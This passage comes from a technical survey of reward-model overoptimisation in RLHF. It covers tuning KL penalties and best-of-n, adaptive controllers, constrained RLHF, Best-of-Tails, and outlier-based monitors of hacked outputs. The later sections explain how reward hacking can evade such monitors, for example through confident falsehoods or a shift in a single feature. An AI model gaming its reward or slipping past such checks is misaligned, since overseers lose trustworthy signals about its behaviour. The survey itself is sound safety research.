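| Setting compared with n = 6 | True reward lost | Share of the possible gain lost | Labels needed per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.081 | 39% | 290 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 5% | 16,000 |
| 8 | 0.0035 | 2% | 150,000 |
| 16 | 0.036 | 17% | 1,500 |
| 32 | 0.078 | 38% | 320 |
| 64 | 0.111 | 54% | 160 |

The settings that are hardest to tell apart are also those where a wrong choice matters least. Telling n = 6 from n = 64 takes about 160 labels per setting, while telling n = 6 from n = 8 takes about 150,000. The developer has little reason to collect that many, since choosing n = 8 by mistake loses only 2 per cent of the gain.

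A coarse grid is therefore good enough. If the developer tries only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the best setting is 8, which still gives 98 per cent of the gain. At 160 labels per setting, the search takes 1,120 judgements and will usually select 4, 8 or 16.

Picking the better of two settings also takes fewer labels than showing that the difference between them is significant. With 160 labels per setting, n = 6 would have a higher average than n = 64 about 98 per cent of the time, and with 50 labels per setting, about 87 per cent of the time. A significance test with 160 labels per setting would detect the difference only about half the time, and raising that to 80 per cent would take about 320 per setting. A developer has to choose some setting anyway, and the one with the higher average is more likely to be better even when the difference is not significant.

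Reusing draws can save many labels when two settings are close. If best-of-6 uses the first six of the eight draws for best-of-8, both return the same response three-quarters of the time, and the judge needs to look only at the remaining quarter. Comparing the two settings then takes about 19,000 judgements instead of about 305,000. Best-of-6 and best-of-64 return the same response on only 9 per cent of prompts, so the saving is small.

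Unreliable judges increase the number of labels needed. Jinnai and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 25 per cent in real preference data. If a quarter of the yes-or-no judgements were wrong at random, the measured difference between any two settings would halve, and the developer would need four times as many labels. Comparing n = 6 with n = 64 would then take over 600 labels per setting. Extra labels do not remove consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers.

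A single setting is also a compromise between different kinds of prompt. Suppose the reward model is right on half of the prompts, where true reward is u, and unreliable on the other half, where true reward is u − u⁹. The average is u − 0.5u⁹, as in the worked example, so the best single n is 6, which gives a true reward of 0.657. If the developer could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, they could use n = 64 for the reliable half and n = 3 for the unreliable half, raising average true reward to 0.742. But they would need enough labels to tune n separately for each kind.

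### Why the winning score is too high

The setting with the highest average ranks first partly because of its quality and partly by chance. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the developer collects 100 yes-or-no labels for each. Each average has a standard error of about 0.05. The highest of ten independent averages exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 0.077, entirely by chance. That is more than a third of the possible gain in the worked example.

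Best-of-n fails for a similar reason. Khalaf and colleagues compare this failure to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Comparing more settings inflates the winner's average further, especially when the number of labels is fixed. If the developer spreads 1,000 labels over 50 equally good settings, each gets only 20, and the winner's average is too high by about 0.25, which is more than the entire possible gain of 0.21. The error is smaller if every setting uses the same prompts, because an unusually easy set then raises all the averages together and doesn't affect which setting wins.

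The winner may still be a sensible choice, but the developer needs new prompts to find out how good it is. Jinnai et al. and Ichihara et al. reported results on separate test prompts, so this kind of luck does not inflate their win rates.

### Using the labels to improve the reward model

Developers can also use trusted labels to train a better reward model, but adding more comparisons of the usual kind does not help much. Under the √(log M) rule that Aouad and colleagues found, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 11,000 would raise the best achievable gain by about 0.5 per cent. In the worked example, using 1,000 labels to lower n from 64 to about 6 would recover more than half of the gain.

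Labels on the optimised policy's outputs should be more useful for training, because they cover the unusual responses that optimisation produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this over four rounds. In each round, the researchers sampled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, labelled them with a gold reward model, retrained the proxy and optimised the policy again. Training each proxy on the data from all rounds so far worked best. True reward improved, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant. The KL weight was 0.0001 throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better reward model would have needed a different weight.

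## Can the strength adjust itself during training?

Researchers have known since 2019 how to adjust the KL weight automatically during training. But the adjustment always needs a target, usually a KL divergence or a proxy score, and choosing that target well requires the same knowledge of true quality as choosing the weight. There is also evidence that the KL divergence is a poor quantity to control.

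### The adaptive KL controller

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the KL divergence they wanted and let β vary. At each step, the controller measures the KL divergence and calculates the relative error,

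e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. β rises when the policy has drifted further than the target, which pulls the policy back, and falls when the policy has drifted less than the target.

One experiment had a target of 8 nats. Suppose β starts at 0.1 and the next three measurements are 12, 9 and 6 nats.

| Step | Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after limiting | New β |
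|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1033 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.1012 |

β can change by at most 2 per cent per step, so correcting a starting value that is ten times too small takes at least 117 steps. That was no obstacle for Ziegler and colleagues, whose runs on this kind of task had about 1,950 batches, but it could be in a run of a few hundred.

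They call this a proportional controller, but only the change in β is proportional to the error, so β itself reflects the sum of all past errors. It keeps rising while the KL divergence is above the target, even if the divergence is already falling, and can end up too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run of this kind in which the proxy reward began to drop halfway through. The paper attributes the drop to the policy having moved so far from the reference policy that the KL term dominated the reward. This was a failure of control rather than reward hacking, which would have raised the proxy reward.

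Engineers usually deal with overshooting by using a PID controller, which adds proportional, integral and derivative terms. In its standard form, with e now the unlimited error,

β = β₀ + K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of errors so far) + K₃ · (change in e since the last step).

The first term responds to the present error, the second responds to an error that persists, and the third reduces the correction when the error is shrinking. With β₀ at 0.1 and gains of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05 (chosen only for illustration), the three measurements in the table give β values of 0.160, 0.106 and 0.064. β falls sharply at the second step, although the KL divergence is still above its target.

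*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) uses a PID controller to hold the average KL divergence near 0.15 nats per token while training a model to examine images and videos with tools such as zooming and text recognition. In a later phase, the model keeps learning from unlabelled test questions, and the KL weight keeps the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20. Without that phase's safety measures, the divergence passed 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. Some limit was therefore necessary, but this comparison gives no evidence that 0.15 is a better target than 0.05 or 0.25. The later phase also measures distance from a slowly updated average of the model, which limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it can eventually drift.

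### A target in place of a weight

The one advantage of a KL target over a KL weight is that the controller automatically adjusts β to suit the scale of the rewards, but the developer still has to know the right target.

In the worked example, true reward is u − 0.5u⁹. If training finds the exact optimum of the proxy percentile minus the KL penalty, true reward is highest at a β of about 0.13, where the KL divergence is 1.05 nats. A controller with a target of 1.05 nats would reach that β automatically. But the best target would be 0.39 nats if true reward were u − u⁹, and no limit would be needed if it were u. The controller receives the same measurements in all three cases, so those measurements can't be used to choose the target.

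In practice, a controller can leave more numbers to choose than it removes. OpenDILab's *kl controller*, part of a training library, requires a target, a starting weight and a horizon that sets how quickly the weight reacts. *ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also sets lower and upper limits on β. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control, but the researchers still searched over starting weights from 0.2 to 0.4. They discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats, because in their experience larger divergences went with repetitive text. The controller could not have made that judgement, which depended on looking at the quality of the outputs.

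Copying a target from an earlier paper is also risky. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or about 0.33 nats per token. Zhou's target of 0.15 nats per token is less than half of that, but would come to 30 nats over a 200-token response.

Developers have mostly stopped using these controllers. According to Lambert, they have gone back to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no KL term, and the widely used training library TRL no longer includes its adaptive controller. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run of about a million episodes with β at zero, in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. That run had a verifiable reward, so a defence was less necessary.

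Another approach has no KL target, and instead makes training more cautious as the KL divergence grows. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true rewards lie within some total distance δ of the proxy's. They train the policy to keep its worst-case regret small, meaning the gap between it and the best policy for whichever rewards turn out to be true. With δ near zero the policy trusts the proxy completely, and with a very large δ it spreads its probability evenly over all responses. They set δ for each prompt by the rule

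δ = δ₀ + α · KL.

The justification is an inequality that holds for any positive constant c. If h is the size of the proxy's error on a response, then

average h under π ≤ (1/c) · [KL(π‖π₀) + log of the average of e^(ch) under π₀].

The developer can measure the first term in the brackets during training. The second depends on the proxy's errors, which are unknown, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant. The developer therefore has to choose α and calibrate δ₀ in a pilot run. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, against 1.27 for the same training algorithm without the correction. A developer without gold labels would not know when to stop each run to get these peak scores.

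### Holding the proxy reward at its peak

The proxy reward can also serve as the target. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines the "proxy point" as the proxy score beyond which further increases lower true quality. Its method first finds this score and then trains the policy to stay there.

They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two proxy rewards. One, METEOR, compares a reply's wording with that of a human reply, and the other scores whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question. They measured true quality as an average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity. They trained policies on each proxy alone, without a KL penalty, and each time true quality rose and then fell. Because the two proxies are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the results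 and took its highest point. This point was at a different pair of scores from the two separate peaks and made a better target.

Their best method reverses the usual arrangement. It minimises the KL divergence, on the condition that each proxy reward equals its target θ. For a single proxy, the policy maximises

−KL + μ · (average proxy reward − θ),

where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that changes during training to enforce the condition. When the average proxy reward is below θ, μ rises and the policy pursues the proxy harder. When the average is above θ, μ falls, and it can become negative, so that training pushes the proxy reward back down. Ziegler's controller does something similar with the roles exchanged, since β acts as a multiplier that enforces a KL target.

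This works well if the targets θ are right. The constrained policies scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning and held up better when training lasted three times as long. But moving the targets 10 per cent in either direction made the results worse. Quality levelled off too soon when the targets were low, and when they were high the policy optimised the proxies past the point where they were useful.

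Finding the targets took ten training runs, with true quality measured throughout. Ordinary reinforcement learning also got ten runs for tuning, so the comparison was fair. To shorten the search, Moskovitz and colleagues tried doing it within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method. With two proxies, the method keeps three candidate pairs of targets. It trains the policy to meet each pair, measures true quality there, and replaces the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the other two. The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten runs of 128,000 steps plus a final run.

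The shorter search saves more than four-fifths of the training, but it still needs a measurement of true quality for every candidate. In one run it settled on a local peak that was not the highest. The researchers warn that the range of achievable targets was small, so the starting candidates may already have included a good one. All their methods need some access to the true objective, and they say it would be better to do without it.

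*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a reimplementation with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a single learned reward model. To find the proxy point, the researchers trained several times without a KL penalty, scored the policies with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, and used the most cautious of the peaks as the target. The constraint then kept the proxy reward close to this target, but the gold reward kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. The researchers conclude that a proxy score may not be enough to define where overoptimisation begins.

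The worked example shows how this can happen. Best-of-6 has an average proxy percentile of 0.857 and a true reward of 0.657. A policy that 71 per cent of the time returns a response from the top of the proxy's ranking, and otherwise returns an ordinary one, has the same average percentile but a true reward of only 0.486. Minimising the KL divergence should eventually rule out such a lopsided policy, but during training the policy can pass through many mixtures of responses that all meet the target.

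### Setting β for each batch or pair

DPO trains on recorded pairs and generates no responses during training, so a controller has no ready measurement of the KL divergence to use. Adaptive versions of DPO use the pairs instead. DPO treats β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of a response, so each pair has a gap, M, between the reward of the preferred response and that of the other.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set the weight for each batch by the rule

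β = β₀ · (1 + α · (M̄ − M₀)),

where M̄ is the batch's average gap and M₀ is a running average from earlier batches. If β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.6 and the batch's gap is 0.5 above the running average, β becomes 0.13. The reasoning is that pairs with an unusually large gap are either already easy for the model or likely to be outliers, so the model should learn from them cautiously. Pairs with a small gap have more to teach and get a smaller β.

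One drawback is that a pair's weight depends on the other pairs that happen to share its batch. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) avoids this by choosing β separately for each pair. The method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model would behave if it had been trained with a slightly different β. It does so by combining the logits (the scores a model gives to each possible next token) of the current model and the reference policy:

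logits at β/λ ≈ λ · (current logits) + (1 − λ) · (reference logits).

For instance, if a token has a logit of 2.0 in the current model and 1.0 in the reference policy, its estimated logit at β/1.1 is 2.1. ε-DPO uses this smaller β for a pair if the weaker penalty would separate the preferred response from the other more clearly, and a larger β if a stronger penalty would. The estimate needs no additional training because both sets of logits are already available.

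These rules may make better use of the data, but they can't detect reward hacking, because they depend only on the recorded preferences and the model's own probabilities. The developer must also choose β₀ and α for β-DPO, and a starting β and perturbation size for ε-DPO.

### Is the KL divergence the right thing to control?

Gao and colleagues tested several KL weights with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, so it acted much like early stopping. The researchers caution that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

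The worked example behaves similarly. The exact optimum with a KL penalty has, by definition, the highest proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. At 0.95 nats, its average proxy percentile is 0.858, just above the 0.857 of best-of-6, which has almost the same divergence. But its true reward is lower, at 0.647 compared with 0.657. The penalised policy does slightly better on the proxy because it returns more responses from the very top of the proxy's ranking, where the proxy is wrong.

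KL divergence measures every change in the policy, whether or not the change relates to the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can use up its KL budget on changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. The researchers who reimplemented constrained RLHF found that how far a policy can safely move also depends on the direction. When they restricted the policy to tokens plausible in the reward model's training data, it could move much further from the reference policy without overoptimisation than it could with a KL penalty.

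Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above t is 1/t². About one response in a million then scores above 1,000, and those that do average 2,000. A policy that returns such a response 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average proxy reward by about 20. The KL divergence is roughly

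0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99) = 0.08 nats.

Responses that score above 100,000 average 200,000, so the policy can gain the same 20 points by producing one in every 10,000 responses, and the divergence falls to about 0.001 nats. This threshold can be raised without limit, so a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. If the high scores are pure error, the policy's true reward is no better than the reference policy's. A controller with a target of 8 nats, or even of 0.1, would not raise β.

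This trick doesn't work with light-tailed errors. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), gaining 20 points in this way would require a KL divergence of close to 20 nats, no matter how rare the chosen responses were. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the true reward. They also examined the score distributions of existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so the theorem probably doesn't explain the reward hacking seen so far. It is more useful as a warning that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety, especially with a new kind of reward.

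### Resetting the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues compared the usual KL penalty with two alternatives. One is reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals, so the penalty restarts from zero.

In theory, updating the reference policy each round only weakens the penalty. Each round ideally multiplies the latest reference probabilities by e^(r/β), so i rounds give the same ideal policy as a single round with weight β/i. A schedule that lowered the weight to β/2, β/3 and so on should therefore work equally well.

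The strength did not adjust itself in the experiments. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and scored them with a gold reward model. For a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, no KL weight they tried, however low, matched the resets. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries.

| Policy | Fixed reference (%) | Reference resets (%) |
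|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The researchers argue that exploitable errors tend to form sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the score. Training that continues for a while after the reward has levelled off tends to settle in flatter regions, where the proxy was more accurate. Each reset then starts from one of these regions. This would explain why the resets worked better than the ideal solution predicts, since the argument about β/i leaves out the path that training takes.

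The second alternative, gradient regularisation, avoids sharp peaks directly. If J is the average proxy reward, the policy maximises J − γ · ‖∇J‖², where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the model's weights. The penalty is large wherever the reward changes steeply. To estimate its effect, the method nudges the weights along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and compares the two gradients. In one setup this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

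Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty did better than the other defences on general instructions. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 44.2 per cent without a defence, 49.2 with resets and a KL penalty, 52.8 with a KL penalty alone and 59.2 with gradient regularisation. When a language model judged grade-school maths answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, true accuracy was 24.2 per cent with a KL penalty and 41.0 with gradient regularisation. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent, while gradient regularisation raised it to 56.2.

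These results make γ an attractive replacement for β, but someone still has to choose its value, and Ackermann and colleagues tuned it by search. They report that performance was not very sensitive to γ, which would make a rough guess safer. They also warn that if a proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region, the method might steer the policy towards the error.

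## Can unlabelled outputs show how strong the defence should be?

Unlabelled outputs can guide the choice only if the developer already knows what the reward model's errors tend to look like. Two recent methods rely on such an assumption. Best-of-Tails makes selection more cautious on prompts where many responses score close to the maximum. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability signals reward hacking when many of the trained policy's responses look unlike the reference policy's. Neither pattern necessarily accompanies reward-model errors, and unlabelled data cannot show whether it does.

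### How Best-of-Tails sets its caution

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, start from soft best-of-n at temperature T and replace its weight, e^(r/T), with one that depends on one more number, α:

weight = (1 + (α − 1) · r/T)^(1/(α − 1)).

The developer first divides the proxy rewards by a maximum score, so they lie between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/T) again, which corresponds to a KL penalty. At α = 2, the weight becomes 1 + r/T, which favours high scores much less. This corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily, so a larger α is a more cautious choice.

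The method chooses α separately for each prompt. It sorts the N scores, takes the highest K, and measures how far each one is from the maximum of 1. The Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, compares these gaps with the gap of the next score down:

κ̂ = the average, over the top K scores, of log((1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − rᵢ)).

The rule for α is then

α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the developer sets. The table works through two prompts with 16 draws each, K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1.

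| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest scores | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.32 |
| Gaps from 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 |
| κ̂ | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| α | 1.89 | 1.44 |

Prompt A gets a more cautious rule because its best scores are close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail. In their model, the share of responses that score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With a maximum of 1, one response in 100 scores above 0.9 when κ is 0.5, and about one in three does when κ is 2.

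Kwa and colleagues used the term in its more usual sense, for rare but enormous errors. Such errors have the opposite effect here. If a reward model occasionally gives a score in the thousands, dividing by the maximum pushes ordinary scores towards 0, so κ̂ becomes tiny and α moves towards 1. Setting α to 1 gives the KL-penalised rule, which such errors can defeat.

### Does a crowded top call for caution?

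Hsu and colleagues justify the rule with an upper bound on how much true reward a selection method loses. The bound falls as the method gains proxy reward and rises with ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. A method that favours the top scores more strongly gains more proxy reward but multiplies the effect of ε, so the better choice depends on the size of ε.

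For heavy tails, a temperature of 0.1 and many draws, the published formulas favour the cautious weight (α = 2) over soft best-of-n once ε exceeds about 0.02. But the formula for soft best-of-n omits terms as large as the ones it includes. The proof expands the weight in powers of the gap from the maximum and stops after the second, although the averages of the higher powers shrink no faster than those of the first two as κ grows. Including the higher powers raises the threshold to about 0.5, or 0.25 at a temperature of 0.01. Since scores run only from 0 to 1, the theory supports caution on these prompts only when the reward model is very inaccurate, but the rule for α does not depend on the model's accuracy.

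The experiments used three policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and about 200 multiple-choice questions on college mathematics and chemistry from the MMLU benchmark. These tasks have known answers, so correctness could serve as the gold reward. The researchers generated 4,096 responses to each prompt, drew samples of 1 to 1,024 from them, and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested on 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward.

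The results appear as curves, without a table of accuracies. As N grew, accuracy under best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while accuracy under the cautious rule, with α fixed at 2, soon stopped improving. Best-of-Tails beat all three on MATH with a Mistral policy and a Gemma reward model. It matched best-of-n on MMLU with a Llama policy and reward model, and behaved like the cautious rule on GSM8K with a Gemma policy and reward model.

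These comparisons leave out an important baseline, using α = 1.5 for every prompt. Without it, we can't tell whether Best-of-Tails did well because it adapted to each prompt or because moderate caution suited most of them. Hsu and colleagues also do not report whether the reward model made more mistakes on prompts with a high κ̂.

The cautious baseline may also have been weaker than it should have been. The exact solution with a chi-squared penalty subtracts a constant from every score before calculating the weights, so a light penalty removes low-scoring responses. The published formula instead only divides the weights by their total. At α = 2, this gives a response that scores 0.95 at most 1.27 times the weight of one that scores 0.75, however low the temperature. If the experiments used this formula, the rule with α = 2 had to level off early.

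### What the developer still has to choose

Best-of-Tails removes the need to set α by hand, but it adds other settings, including κ₀, which Hsu and colleagues set to the median κ̂ across prompts. Half of the prompts therefore get an α of at least 1.5, however good or bad the reward model is.

They tested this choice on GSM8K with one policy and one reward model, trying κ₀ from 0.001 to 5. A very small κ₀ turned the method into the cautious rule and a very large one turned it into soft best-of-n, so κ₀ also controls the strength of the defence. An intermediate value worked best, but they needed correct answers to find that out. The temperature, which they varied from 0.001 to 1, also controls the strength.

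The developer also chooses K, the number of top scores to use. The standard error of κ̂ is roughly κ/√K. The researchers use K = √N, so the error is about 18 per cent of κ with 1,024 draws and 38 per cent with 50. They acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws, and that both K and κ₀ need validation.

The choice of maximum score also affects κ̂, and most reward models have no natural maximum. Doubling the maximum halves every score and lowers κ̂ for prompt A from 0.81 to 0.11. Recalculating the median κ̂ would offset only part of this change, because prompts do not all shift by the same proportion.

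### Counting unusual responses

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is a check on the trained policy's responses rather than a rule for selecting them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calculates it inside InfoRM, a type of reward model introduced in *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, then calculates the reward from that vector alone. Its training objective favours correct predictions of people's preferences and penalises the amount of information in the vector. The penalty is weighted by β, which is separate from the KL weight used in training the policy. This is meant to keep the features that matter to people and discard the rest, such as length.

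To find outliers, the developer first passes responses from the reference policy through InfoRM. They calculate the mean of the vectors, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. For a response from the trained policy with vector s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose the vector had two independent features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean on the first feature would have a d² of 4, while one 0.5 units from the mean on the second would have a d² of 25.

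If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, their d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per number in the vector. That distribution gives each response a p-value, the chance that a reference response would lie at least as far out. With two features, the p-value is e^(−d²/2), or 0.14 for the first response and 0.000004 for the second. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of the trained policy's responses whose p-value falls below a cut-off such as 0.01.

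Real vectors are not exactly normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues drop the reference responses furthest from the centre. Because the remaining responses are more tightly clustered than the full set, a cut-off of 0.01 may flag more than 1 per cent of ordinary responses.

### The evidence, and what GPT-4 counted as hacking

Miao and colleagues trained four policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. They collected responses to prompts from 15 datasets and had GPT-4 label the hacked ones. For every policy and dataset, the hacked responses were far from the reference responses, while normal responses overlapped with them. The researchers show this in plots but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

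They also tracked the outlier share during training, for all four policies on three of the datasets and for Llama 2 on all 15. With a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. These policies also did worse in GPT-4's evaluations late in training, so the two measures broadly agreed.

However, GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. In one example of straying, an answer about soil for cacti goes on to explain how to move a succulent outdoors. These are real cases of reward hacking, but they are conspicuous enough that a developer could find many of them by reading samples. The labelling prompt did not mention false claims, flattery or faulty reasoning. The experiments therefore support using outliers to detect obvious hacking, but provide little evidence about subtler kinds.

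The method also depends on the type of reward model. The researchers found that outliers in a standard reward model's internal representations did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer who optimises against a standard model would therefore have to train an InfoRM as well, just for monitoring.

### Using the outlier share to tune and stop

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a defence, by subtracting γ · d from each response's reward during training. They choose both γ and β in an appendix by watching the outlier share. With Llama 2, the share rose late in training when either weight was below 0.1, and stayed low at 0.1 and above. They recommend 0.1 for both, to prevent outliers without restricting the policy more than necessary. GPT-4 win rates were also highest at 0.1, which is encouraging, although they checked each weight with only one policy and one dataset.

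The share of outliers isn't enough to choose γ, because a larger γ penalises distance more heavily and so keeps responses closer to the reference policy's. Choosing the γ with the fewest outliers would therefore tend to select the strongest defence available, whereas choosing by proxy reward selects the weakest. The reference policy itself would have almost no outliers, even though it has not improved at all. The developer has to decide what share of outliers is acceptable, then use the smallest γ that stays within that limit. Miao and colleagues give no general figure for the limit.

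A low outlier share is also weak evidence that the penalty has prevented hacking, because training against d reduces the outlier share directly, whether or not the responses improve.

For early stopping, the developer monitors the outlier share and stops training when it rises. With Llama 2 and a standard reward model, this produced much higher GPT-4 win rates than training to the end. It also beat a KL penalty whose weight the researchers had chosen by hand from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. But the appendix does not specify how large a rise should stop the run.

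In 2024, Miao and colleagues used a different index for the same purpose. To compute it, they grouped the trained policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference response, and added up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. They acknowledged that this kind of monitoring involved some delay and required generating responses to test prompts.

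### Two worlds with the same outputs

Two developers could use the same reference policy, reward model and prompts but have different users. The first developer's users want exactly what the reward model measures, so their true reward equals the proxy percentile u. The second developer's users dislike the responses the reward model ranks highest, and their true reward is u − 0.5u⁹, as in the worked example.

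Both developers see the same responses, the same scores, the same vectors inside the reward model and the same disagreement within any ensemble. A rule that uses only this information must give both the same strength. But the first developer should draw as many samples as possible, while the second should use best-of-6.

If the rule recommends n = 6, the first developer loses 0.127 of true reward compared with n = 64. If it recommends n = 64, the second loses 0.111 compared with n = 6. Recommending n = 17 limits the loss to about 0.04 for either developer, but calculating that value requires knowing what the two possibilities are.

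Best-of-Tails has the same problem. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to κ = 1 in its model, so it would choose the same α for both developers. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability would also be the same for both at any given setting, because it depends only on the responses. More unlabelled data would make each calculation more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the developers.

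Old preference labels would help only where the two groups of users disagree about ordinary responses, which may be rare.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a similar result for classifiers. They consider a researcher who fully knows the original labelled data and the new inputs, but has no labels for the new inputs. Without further assumptions about the classifier, the researcher can work out its accuracy on the new data only by assuming enough about what has changed to determine how the new labels depend on the inputs.

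In their example, the mix of inputs has changed, either because one class has become more common or because the inputs have shifted while the chance of each label for a given input has stayed the same. The new inputs look identical in both cases but the classifier's error rate differs, so any method that estimates the error rate correctly from them in one case must get it wrong in the other.

Such methods can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose a simple way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data. On labelled data, they find a confidence threshold such that the share of examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy. Their estimate is the share of new examples above the same threshold. Across several image and text benchmarks, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The necessary assumption must have roughly held for the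 changes in data they tested, which included corrupted images and unfamiliar subgroups.

Reward hacking is a harder case because optimisation shifts outputs towards responses that the reward model overrates. A relationship between confidence and accuracy that holds for blurred photographs may not hold for those responses.

### When unusual responses are likely to be bad

The assumption behind outlier detection is most plausible when the reward model learned from responses like the reference policy's and optimisation has since moved the policy far from them. The experiment on supported and unsupported responses fits this pattern, since the proxy was much less reliable on the unsupported ones. The caution penalty of Yu, Wu and Block also relies on the proxy being less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

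Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect it. If true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in InfoRM's vector, and training has found weights close to the right ones, the largest possible error in a response's score is proportional to the response's distance from the centre. Subtracting γ · d then amounts to optimising the worst-case reward. Distance only limits how wrong a score could be, so a distant response may still have an accurate score. The argument also assumes that the vector contains everything that matters to users.

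That last condition can fail when the labellers missed something. If they rarely noticed false claims, InfoRM might not learn to record whether a response is true. A confident falsehood could then have nearly the same vector as a correct answer, and the policy could produce many more of them without creating any outliers. The solution in Wang's experiments that went wrong only in its last line might also have a typical vector.

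Hacking can also go undetected when it changes a single feature. For example, suppose each response is represented by 128 independent, normally distributed numbers, and the outlier cut-off is 0.01. If training shifts every response by three standard deviations in one direction, the outlier share rises only from 1 to about 4 per cent. The other 127 features dilute the signal, even if the policy is exploiting that one heavily.

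A small change in many features has a much larger effect. A shift of half a standard deviation in all 128 directions would raise the outlier share to about 33 per cent, even if it reflected only a new style of writing. Good training can also produce unusual responses. If the reference policy rarely solves a difficult kind of problem, a policy that usually solves it will look very different, and a penalty on distance will discourage the improvement.

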